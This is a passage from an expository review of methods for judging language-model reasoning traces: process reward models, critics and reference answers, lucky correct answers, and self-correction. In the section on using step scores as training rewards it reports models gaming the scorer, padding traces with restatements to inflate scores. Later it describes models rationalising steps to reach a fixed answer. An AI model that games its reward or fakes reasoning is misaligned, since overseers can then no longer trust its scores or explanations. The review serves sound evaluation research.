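An evaluator that rarely flags errors can give a user false confidence in a trace, while one that flags them too readily, as GPT-5.5 did here, will cause a model to revise sound reasoning. Process reward models were weakest on mistakes about outside knowledge, such as a false statement about biology, and missed 67.2% of them. A scorer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without subject knowledge, but it needs that knowledge to check the premises themselves.

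Letting a critic think first usually helped. GPT-5.5's average on LSR-Ben rose from 50.1 to 58.9. Gemini-3.8-flash gained less than a point overall and got slightly worse on analogies. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overthought simple comparisons there.

In tasks for AI agents, a step is often an action, such as opening a page or clicking a button. GPRM-14B found the first mistake in 54.0% of failed agent runs, although it was trained only on mathematics. GPT-4.1 found it in 28.0% with a plain prompt and 45.0% within a purpose-built debugging system. These figures cover only failed runs, whereas ProcessBench also includes traces without errors, so they don't show how often GPRM-14B would report a mistake in a successful run. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses two newer benchmarks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In one, people have marked every step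 right or wrong.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a specialised scorer for programming, which judges the steps in writing a software test meant to expose a bug. It agreed with human-verified labels on 77.1% of steps. The paper's other figures imply that always choosing the more common label would have been right on about 57% of steps.

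### Judging a model's most confident traces

All these methods judge one trace at a time, but a model can write many different traces for the same question, so anyone comparing models has to decide which traces to count. *Filtered Reasoning Score* proposes counting only the traces in which the model was most confident, because systems in use often pick their answer by confidence.

The researchers had each model write 16 traces per problem. They measured confidence by taking the least probable tenth of the tokens in a trace and averaging the probabilities that the model had given them. They then ranked all of a model's traces on a benchmark, kept the top 10%, and had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of 50. It gave each trace a mark from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, coherence, utility and groundedness:

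reasoning score = average of (mark − 1) ÷ 4 over the four standards

A trace with marks of 5, 5, 4 and 2 gets a score of (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the average of these scores over the sampled traces, usually written out of 100.

Two models that each answered 63.6% of the MATH500 problems correctly differed by 16.5 points on this score. The score also depended on the filter. When the researchers narrowed the selection from the most confident half of the traces to the most confident tenth, the average for a small DeepSeek model rose from 72.2 to 79.9, while the average for Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning fell from 81.5 to 69.7. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces had the highest accuracy of any model's, at 79.3%, but many combined a correct answer with very poor reasoning, so a user who took its confidence as a sign of good reasoning would be misled.

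The judge scored traces on four standards but in effect gave only two marks, one for logic and one for groundedness, because its marks for consistency, coherence and utility were so closely correlated (0.90 to 0.98). It was also given the correct answer, which may have led it to give higher marks to traces that reached that answer. Its marks were within one point of human marks 78% of the time, which is a loose standard for agreement on a five-point scale.

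The researchers also compared the judge with a process reward model. Their scores were almost unrelated across all traces (a correlation of 0.15), but the correlation was 0.78 among confident traces. Two measures of reasoning quality that both look reasonable can therefore give conflicting scores for most of what a model writes, and the only way to tell which is right is to check the steps themselves.

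### When the score becomes the reward

Adding a step score to training that rewards only right answers could penalise the false rates in Trace 2, but in practice models learn to exploit the score. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for keeping learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training, and Kim and Yang encountered a similar problem when they rewarded argument structure alone.

In a recent example, Gadetsky and colleagues trained one scorer on the human labels in PRM800K and used it as the only reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds, but lasted several hundred with a smaller model. They had based the reward on the worst step in each trace, a design meant to make this kind of exploitation harder.

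The unsupervised scorer from Gadetsky and colleagues worked better as a training reward. Both mathematics models completed their training with it, and the smaller one ended about 4 points more accurate than when it was rewarded for right answers. But a third, general-purpose model learned to exploit both scorers. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference. They acknowledge that the best supervised scorers locate errors better than theirs does, so how well a scorer finds errors is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

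Combining step scores with a reward for right answers does not automatically solve the problem. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of combining them in *Beyond Correctness*. The first adds a trace's average step score to its reward. The second uses step scores only to choose which attempts to train on. The system generates more attempts than it needs, keeps the correct ones with the highest step scores and a random selection of the incorrect ones, and then rewards right answers as usual. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

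| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 37.2 | 49.9 | 23.6 |
| Step scores added to the reward | 35.3 | 47.3 | 15.7 |
| Step scores used as a filter | 40.2 | 50.6 | 25.4 |

Adding the scores made every model less accurate than ignoring them. The traces became longer and more repetitive because a model can raise its average score by padding. For example, a trace with two steps that score 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.6. If the model adds eight restatements of the question that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.88 even though the bad step is still there.

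Filtering puts less pressure on the scorer because the model isn't rewarded for each extra point of step score. Some pressure remains because high-scoring traces are still more likely to be kept for training. The filter is also fairly imprecise. Ye and colleagues had Claude identify right-answer traces with flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-scoring half of all right-answer traces removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would have removed.

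Exploitation of the scorer matters for evaluation as well as for training. A high step score is evidence of sound reasoning as long as flawed traces rarely get high scores. Training against the score makes such traces common, because it favours any text that scores high, including text scored high by mistake. A score of 0.9 is therefore weaker evidence about a model that has trained on the scorer than about one that has not. Process rewards need an outside check, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that the test is circular if the judge comes from the same model family as the scorer that supplied the reward.

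Ye and colleagues used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, after training. It found flaws in 8% of the correct responses from the model trained on right answers alone and 6% of those from the model trained with the filter.

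## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A conclusion can be true even though the reasons someone gives for it fail. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, used such cases to argue against a common definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all philosophers who study knowledge agree that a belief like this is not knowledge. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases and the luck in them epistemic luck.

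Trace 2 of the tap problem also reaches "2 hours" by luck, because the errors in its two rates cancel out. But Smith had good evidence for his false premise, while both rates in Trace 2 contradict the question. A model that took both rates from a manual whose misprints happened to cancel out would be closer to Smith's case.

In the same year as Gettier's paper, the philosopher Michael Clark proposed repairing the definition of knowledge by requiring that a person's grounds contain nothing false. This rules out Smith and Trace 2, but it seems too strict. Ted Warfield later described a speaker who counts 53 people in the room and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, because one person changed seats and the speaker counted them twice. The premise is false, yet surely the speaker knows that there are enough handouts. Evaluators who find a false step behind a right answer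 must likewise decide whether to count errors like the speaker's, and their figures depend heavily on that choice.

### Four kinds of error behind a right answer

Yeadon and colleagues looked for reasoning errors in answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept 79 that had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. Of these, 83 reached a wrong answer and 154 reached the right one, but 24 of the 154 contained an error.

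Under one set of labelling rules, a model may try an approach and drop it, but every false claim it makes counts as an error, even if the model withdraws the claim or never uses it. If a slip in algebra leads the model to drop an approach, the slip still counts. A plausible claim without support does not count as an error, and neither does a skipped derivation unless the next step is wrong.

The researchers then sorted the 24 errors by their relation to the answer. The examples in the table adapt the tap problem.

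| Kind of error | Traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or made while exploring | 8 | The model asserts that the taps take 4.5 hours, then withdraws the claim |
| A side claim | 7 | The model adds that tap B is three times as fast as tap A, but never uses this |
| Leaves the answer unaffected | 7 | Asked only whether the tank fills within 3 hours, the model puts the combined rate at 65 litres an hour |
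| Destroys the support for the answer | 2 | Trace 2 |

In one physics trace, the model made a side claim that misdescribed a wave passing through a slab of material. The mistake changed the wave's phase, but the question was only about its amplitude. In another trace, the model put the same wrong factor into both halves of a calculation, but the two copies multiplied to one, so the answer was unaffected.

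Errors cancel in both that last case and Trace 2, but the two differ when we remove the false claims. The physics calculation gives the same result without the extra factor, but Trace 2 has no basis for the combined rate of 60 without its two rates.

In one of the two traces in the last group, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on the bridge of a violin. It argued that the amplitude decreases and answered "down". The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. In the other trace, the model had to count how many values of a quantity lie below 14. It wrongly argued that the values come in identical pairs. The two it treated as identical are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so its count was right.

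The second of these resembles the speaker's miscount, which shows how hard it is to draw the line. Yeadon and colleagues put it in the last group because the model argued incorrectly for the pair and also used a wrong frequency.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its check of 239 correct answers to AIME problems. Two language models separately graded each derivation as fully valid, mostly valid with flaws that don't affect the answer, wrong in a way that undermines the answer, or "not sure". The models agreed on 228 of the 239, although both could be mistaken even where they agree.

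Which errors matter depends on why someone is reading the trace. A reader checking whether the argument supports the answer can ignore errors in claims the answer doesn't depend on. But an engineer who plans to reuse an intermediate result, such as a combined rate of 65 litres an hour, needs that figure to be correct. An error that the model corrects may even count in its favour, since being open to revision includes withdrawing a false claim for a good reason.

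### How common it is

Several groups have measured how often right answers and faulty steps occur together. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had mathematicians check solutions. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, used language models to score traces from three small models. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, had people check reasoning about supplied documents and passages. For *EngTrace*, a program recalculated the arithmetic models showed when solving engineering problems.

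| Source | Share | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 51.8% | 500 right-answer solutions to olympiad problems | Any error, including a missing justification |
| Advani | 50% to 69%, by model | Right answers from three small models | An average step score below 0.8 |
| Pham and colleagues | 49.5% | Traces with at least one ungrounded step | A right final answer |
| *EngTrace* | 0.6% to 23.2%, by model | Right answers from 11 models | A displayed calculation that the program flags |
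| Yeadon and colleagues | 15.6% | 154 right-answer physics traces | Any false claim |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 1.3% | The same 154 traces | An error that destroys the answer's support |

The last two rows of this table describe the same traces, but their figures differ by a factor of twelve solely because they use different definitions. The table therefore doesn't show that olympiad solutions are more often faulty than engineering ones.

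The best-known of these figures, 51.8%, is now dated because the solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models available in 2024. The share was much lower on easier problems, at 3.5% for school-level word problems, 18.8% for the MATH competition set and 32.2% for another olympiad set. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the 51.8% while discussing shortcut reasoning, in which a model writes invalid steps but guesses the answer directly from the question. The figure doesn't measure how often models do that, because it also includes solutions that only left out a justification.

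Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of all solutions because annotators could not agree on where the first error was, or whether there was one. On these olympiad problems, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the fault-free solutions that stayed in the benchmark but only 48% of the faulty ones. The discards therefore probably removed more faulty solutions than sound ones, which would make 51.8% too low by the benchmark's own definition.

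Even on the school-level problems in GSM8K, Advani found flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of the right answers from three models, whereas Zheng and colleagues found errors behind only 3.5%. Two of Advani's three models also belong to the Qwen and Llama families, so I doubt that differences between models explain most of this gap. Advani's scoring rule probably explains more. Language models gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. A four-step trace therefore fails if two steps lose half a mark each, while a ten-step trace passes with two steps entirely wrong.

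Still, some of the flaws are real. Advani gives the example of a model that was asked for 15% of 80 and wrote that 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16.

#### Reversed and partial counts

The figure from Pham and colleagues is the share of faulty traces that reach right answers, while the other figures give the share of right answers that have faulty traces. These shares can differ widely. Suppose 100 of 200 traces contain an ungrounded step, and that 50 of these and 90 of the other 100 reach the right answer. Then 50 of the 140 right answers, or 36%, have an ungrounded step behind them. If only 20 of the 200 traces contained an ungrounded step and the success rates stayed the same, the share would be 10 out of 172, or 6%.

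The researchers also chose their 437 test traces because three language models had disagreed about the steps, so the sample is harder to judge than ordinary output. A true step could fail because the supplied text did not support it, so models sometimes reached right answers after ungrounded steps by relying on facts they had memorised. In other traces, the model corrected itself later.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether rewarding right answers makes the problem worse. When they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on answers alone, its score on questions about documents rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but its groundedness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for grounded steps raised groundedness to 74.6 and improved the answers slightly. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern more weakly, and a 4-billion-parameter model lost no groundedness. The gains from the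 extra reward may look larger than they are, because Qwen3.5-27B helped label the data that trained the step scorer and then measured the result. This doesn't affect the fall under answer-only training, which used no step scorer.

The program behind *EngTrace* can flag only the arithmetic a model writes out. Qwen3-235B had the highest flag rate, 23.2%, and displayed about ten checkable calculations per response, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest, 0.6%, and displayed about three. The flags are reliable, since an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 they reached a decision on. But in a separate set of 300 responses, experts marked 178 wrong steps behind right answers, and the program and a language model together found only 36% of the wrong steps in such responses.

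Of those 178 steps, 175 were slips in calculation. Misunderstandings were rare, but automatic checks would also have had trouble finding them. To test this, the researchers planted 60 misstated rules in sound solutions without changing any numbers. In one, a step defined a channel's hydraulic radius as its wetted perimeter divided by its area, instead of area divided by perimeter. The calculation still divided area by perimeter, so the result was right, but a student who copied the stated rule would get the next problem wrong. The program missed all 60 misstated rules, and none of four language models caught more than about a third.

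#### People disagree about the same trace

Even people who follow the same rules often disagree about where a reasoning trace first goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained the first error. They were within one step of each other 64% of the time. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploration. The annotators also rated each trace's coherence, but 92% of the ratings were identical, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped that question.

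Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces in the main set. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237 in a debate with GPT-5.5. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of the traces both had labelled. Where both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and decided the labels for 16 of the 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained errors.

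Only two right answers among the 154 traces lost their support, which is encouraging but gives an imprecise estimate of the true rate. If the traces were independent, a count of two would be compatible with a rate from about 0.2% to 4.6%. The real range is wider because up to three traces share each question.

### Critics who know the answer

Critic models are mainly useful for finding errors that the answer does not reveal, but tests of critics often supply the correct answer because benchmarks include one. Yeadon and colleagues tested how this affects eight critics, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. Each critic read a whole trace, reported whether it contained an error, and named the first false step. Sometimes the critic saw no reference answer, and sometimes it saw the correct one, described as either unverified or known to be correct. Both descriptions came with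 a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty traces flagged + share of fault-free traces passed)

Guessing and flagging every trace both score 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, flagged 97.2% of the faulty traces but passed only 7.8% of the fault-free ones, so it scored ½ × (0.972 + 0.078) = 0.525. The table shows averages over the eight critics.

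| | No answer | Unverified answer | Answer known to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| First error located exactly | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 |

Giving the critics the reference answer seems to make them much better, but a rule that ignores the reasoning does better still. The rule flags every trace whose final answer differs from the reference and passes the rest. It catches all 83 traces with wrong answers, misses all 24 with right answers but errors in the reasoning, and passes all 130 fault-free traces. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (83 ÷ 107 + 1) = 0.888, although it cannot locate errors.

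Most of the critics' improvement came from the same comparison. When they had the certified answer, the share of wrong-answer traces they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. The share they flagged of the 24 traces that reached right answers but contained errors fell by 8.3 points. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so 24 traces are too few to establish a decline, but there is no sign of improvement. Among all traces with right answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

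Supplying the certified answer also made models of very different skill look nearly equal on wrong-answer traces. With it, Claude Fable 5 flagged 98.8% of those traces and Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2%. Without it, Claude Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844, while Qwen3-32B had 0.528, little better than guessing.

Critics given the answer were somewhat better at locating errors, but they also placed more of their flags too late. They flagged a step after the first error in 34.7% of faulty traces, compared with 20.9% without the answer. This would happen if critics worked backwards from the conclusion until they found something suspicious, although the experiment does not establish that they do.

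#### False reference answers

The comparison so far uses different traces, so errors in traces that reach the right answer might just be harder to spot. To rule this out, the researchers tested seven of the critics by keeping each trace the same and changing only the answer they described as correct.

In one experiment, critics judged 82 traces with wrong answers after being told that each trace's own answer was correct. They flagged these traces 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a critic had found the exact first error without help. The critic passed the trace in 98 of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 2 when given the true one.

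The researchers also took 50 traces labeled fault-free and told the critics that another model's wrong answer to the same question was correct. The flagging rate rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 199 cases, a critic passed a trace when given the true answer but flagged it when given the false one. In 165 of these, the critic blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the labels showed no error, rather than the conclusion.

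Stronger critics were no harder to mislead. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces without help, but 19.2% when the false answer matched the trace's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

A critic that is told an answer is right should become less suspicious of the reasoning. Of all 237 traces, 45% contain an error, but only 16% of those with a right answer do. Yeadon and colleagues accept this and object only to treating the resulting score as a measure of how well the critic checks reasoning. I agree, but a critic that has already found a specific false step has reason to flag the trace whether or not the answer is right. In over half of such cases, the critic failed to flag the trace after being falsely told that the answer was right.

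The people and models that labelled the traces could have made the same mistake, because they had the reference answers too. If knowing that an answer was right made them less watchful, more than 24 right answers may have errors in their reasoning. Similarly, in *EngTrace*, whether an answer was right almost completely predicted whether human experts rated its reasoning as sound overall.

All the errors in the physics traces were ordinary mistakes, and most of them did not weaken the argument. The results are weak evidence of how critics would handle reasoning that a model wrote to deceive them.

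### What a fair test should include

Researchers testing whether critics can check reasoning should run the test at least once without the reference answer, report results separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and have the critic locate the error. Yeadon and colleagues also recommend swapping in a false reference answer. If the verdict on an unchanged trace flips, the critic is relying on the reference answer.

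Withholding the answer can make reasoning harder to judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning well, because both tasks need the same knowledge. The mathematicians who labelled ProcessBench also struggled, becoming so hesitant on hard problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

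One compromise is to ask critics for a verdict before revealing the answer, then ask again afterwards. When Yeadon and colleagues did this, the critics located 41.8% of first errors exactly, the best result of any arrangement. But after seeing the answer, they also withdrew some correct flags on traces with right answers, so a test should record both verdicts. *EngTrace* instead gives its judge model the correct value of each intermediate quantity, so the judge can look for those values without solving the problem. However, a trace can still reach the right values using a wrong rule, as the hydraulic radius example shows.

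The information a judge needs also depends on the task. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) changed what three judges saw on seven benchmarks and found that this mattered more than the choice of judge. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer, but on news summaries, a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the original article. Yeadon and colleagues found instead that the choice of critic mattered more, since several strong critics without the answer beat weaker ones that had it. Their result may differ because their critics varied far more in ability than the three judges did.

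### When the reference answer is wrong

False reference answers also occur in real benchmarks. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer incorrect or physically impossible in 16. They kept 79 questions and corrected the answers to 14 of them before testing the critics. They also dropped questions that allowed more than one defensible answer. One of these, about metal fatigue, depended on the assumed maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would have been marked wrong even though its reasoning was sound.

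These 99 questions were multi-step physics problems, so the 16% rate may not hold for the rest of the exam or for other benchmarks. Wrong reference answers distort the judgment of individual steps as well as the final score. When a model reasons correctly but is marked wrong, a critic that relies on the reference may report a nonexistent error in its steps to explain the mismatch. The critic is also less likely to detect a faulty step if it leads to the same mistake as the reference, and training on answers marked right would reinforce that step.

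Checking the reasoning carefully can expose mistakes in the reference answers, because a sound derivation that ends in a "wrong" answer is a reason to recheck the reference. Zheng and colleagues found some solutions in which annotators saw no error but the answer did not match. These were fewer than 1% and came mostly from the olympiad problems. The researchers discarded them all, though some may have been right and others may have contained errors that the annotators missed.

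## Real and apparent self-correction

Models sometimes correct their own errors, as in several of the physics traces. But a model can also write that it is reconsidering without doing so. A passage in a trace is a real revision if it meets four conditions.

- Something prompts it, such as a conflict with the question or an answer that is ready to check.
- The model gives a reason that bears on the claim in doubt.
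- The model changes a commitment or tests it in a new way.
- Later steps take account of the result.

Trace 3 of the tap problem meets all four. Prompted by a conflict with the question, the model drops the average, gives its reason, and then works from the rates. In Trace 4, having an answer is enough to prompt a check, but "Wait, let me double-check. Yes." gives no reason and tests nothing, so later steps have nothing to take into account. The model could have made this a real check by adding up the water the taps deliver in 2 hours. The answer would stay the same, but a reader would have another reason to accept it.

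These conditions apply only to the text, so a passage that meets them does not show how the model reached its answer.

### Repetition, wavering and rationalisation

The most common form of apparent self-correction is repetition. A model might write "120 ÷ 60 = 2. Let me verify: 120 ÷ 60 = 2." *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes passages that only affirm the preceding reasoning, including one that a model wrote after already giving the correct answer.

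A wavering model changes its answer without a new reason, as in "2 hours. Or is it 4.5? No, 2." A user's challenge can prompt similar changes. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that models performed worse after someone challenged their answers, although a bare "Are you sure?" contains no information about the problem.

Rationalisation is harder to spot because the model gives reasons for it. The model has a fixed answer and adjusts the steps to reach it. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*) came across clear cases while producing examples of pupils' errors to test AI tutors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a maths problem and a wrong answer, and asked for a seventh-grader's reasoning in which one natural mistake led to that answer.

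In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10, but the target answer was 4. The model correctly wrote x − 3 + 5 = 12 and found x = 10. It then added that, since Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4. The equation had already accounted for the 3 spoons, and the 6 has no basis in the problem, so only the target answer explains the subtraction. The step still looks like a revision because the model cites a fact and changes its answer.

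Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge". A judge model gave 23.8% of 26,584 traces the lowest score for realism, but that score also covered traces with broken arithmetic or invented numbers, so the figure is not a rate of fudging. It does not show how often models rationalise in ordinary use either, because the researchers had asked for a particular wrong answer.

They also tested whether the steps led to the answer. They removed each trace's final answer and had a small model, trained to continue flawed work, finish the trace. The model reached the intended answer for 42.9% of the traces, although the judge had given 67.3% of them full marks for realism. An evaluator could use a similar test to find where a fudge begins. For example, anyone who continued the spoon trace from x = 10 would answer 10.

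### Valid reflections and reflection markers

*THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) counts a reflection as valid if it correctly identifies an earlier error or adds a new insight that confirms an earlier conclusion. Invalid reflections repeat what the model has already concluded or introduce mistakes.

reflection quality = valid reflections ÷ all reflections

A trace with five reflections scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 if one finds an error, two confirm the answer by a new route and two repeat it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the traces of eleven models on 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.9%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 61.9%. Some of the published scores conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own score is 76.5% overall but 93.0% on simple questions and 90.3% on difficult ones, and an average over all the questions can't be lower than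 both.

*THINK-Bench* also counts phrases such as "alternatively" to estimate how often a model changes its approach. Qwq-plus averaged 22.6 changes per response and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.28, yet Claude answered more questions correctly (94.3% versus 89.6%). *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) measures reflection by counting markers such as "Wait", which would include the one in Trace 4. Its training method raised the average from 3.6 to 7.5 markers per response, which the paper treats as a sign that the model re-evaluates possible errors.

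In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested what the markers do by stopping two small DeepSeek models from writing them. Their list included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", along with ordinary words such as "we" and "let". In one condition, they used the prompt to tell the model to avoid these words. In the other, they used software to set to zero the probability of any token that would complete a listed word. The table gives the percentage of correct first attempts with and without the software block.

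| Benchmark | 1.5B model | 1.5B, markers blocked | 7B model | 7B, markers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 28.0 | 28.5 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7 | 8.9 | 38.7 | 41.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 89.5 |

Blocking the markers helped on general tasks and had mixed effects in mathematics. Blocking random words or equally frequent words gave lower scores than blocking the markers, so the effect did not come from disrupting the text in general. The prompt removed markers less reliably than blocking did and sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

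The models also kept reflecting without the markers. A judge model sorted responses by whether they contained any checking, and on GSM8K almost all of the 7B model's reflective responses remained reflective under the block. In one response, the model identified a contradiction, wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem, and replaced 170 with 350 because it had left out the sister's apples. That passage meets all four conditions and contains none of the listed markers.

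The results come from two related models. Yu and colleagues also capped responses at 4,096 tokens, and a response that hit the cap before reaching an answer would be marked wrong, so part of any gain could come from shorter traces rather than better ones.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Before reasoning models, researchers hoped that a model could improve an answer by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer, and answer again. The last column of the table shows the results when software compared each answer with the known correct answer and ended the review as soon as the model was right.

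| Model and benchmark | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Review until right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this kind of stopping rule, which prevents a review from changing a right answer. Without it, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also found that on GSM8K, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5, using nine responses in all, was right 83.0% of the time, while taking the most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2%.

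Another problem with repeated review is that asking again hints that the answer was wrong. To avoid this, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers, criticise each one, and then produce a final answer from all four and their criticisms. Review helped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, where an automatic measure of answer quality rose from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several documents, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%.

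Reasoning models review their work inside the trace, without a separate request. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight such models on mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every point where a trace reached a candidate answer, and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first candidate to the final answer. These gains are better than the losses Huang and colleagues found, but the reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

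The count omits mistakes that a model corrects before it reaches a candidate answer, so it understates how much the models correct overall. It also groups reflections that test an answer in a new way with those that only repeat earlier reasoning, so it is compatible with the high scores for reflection quality in *THINK-Bench*. *THINK-Bench* counts a reflection as valid if it confirms an answer by a new method, while Kang and colleagues count the same reflection as changing nothing.

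Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth. The models trained on six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on one, and 3.75 points of that came from better first answers. Every training trace reached the right answer, though, so the models had few examples of corrected mistakes to learn from.

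Reinforcement learning seems to have made reflection more helpful, at least in models that answer questions about videos. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) reports that reflection lowered accuracy before the models were trained with rewards for right answers but raised it afterwards, while the accuracy of first answers stayed flat. Its explanation starts with the chance that reflection corrects a wrong first answer and the chance that it replaces a right one with a wrong one.

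final accuracy = first accuracy × (1 − break) + (1 − first accuracy) × repair

Suppose a model that revises its first answer ends up right 95% of the time when that answer was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Being right at first then raises its chance of a reward by only 65 percentage points. As the model gets better at correcting wrong first answers, training puts less pressure on it to get the first answer right.

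### Planted errors

Natural errors are awkward to study because someone has to find them first, so researchers often plant an error instead. In the tap problem, they might begin a trace with "Tap A gives 120 ÷ 6 = 30 litres an hour" and let the model continue.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can react to a false reasoning step. In one test, the false step was that the Golgi apparatus, which packages proteins, produces a cell's energy. A model could bypass this claim and continue reasoning about mitochondria, correct it openly, or follow it to the wrong answer. Bypassing the claim can produce the right answer, but it leaves the error in the trace and, unlike an open correction, doesn't give the reader a reason for the change.

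Essential AI used planted errors to test whether this ability comes from reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), it gave OLMo-2 models corrupted traces, each ending in "Wait,", at 40 points during pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The models overcame at least one planted error in 231 of 240 combinations of model and dataset. One error is an easy standard to meet, but the models also overcame more errors as training went on. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) cites other evidence that models reflect before reinforcement learning, but notes that this reflection does not reliably correct errors.

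Essential AI also varied the last words of the corrupted trace. When the trace ended with "Wait," and a model then explicitly identified an error, it did about as well as when the trace ended with "Wait, I made a mistake". When it identified no error, it did about as well as when nothing was added. "Wait," therefore helped through the explicit corrections that sometimes followed it.

The researchers counted every other right answer as "implicit reflection", which would include answers from a model that ignored the planted steps or guessed. Models were also worse at overcoming their own errors. In 154 of the 240 combinations, they corrected at least one, although the questions were ones that every version of the model had previously got wrong.

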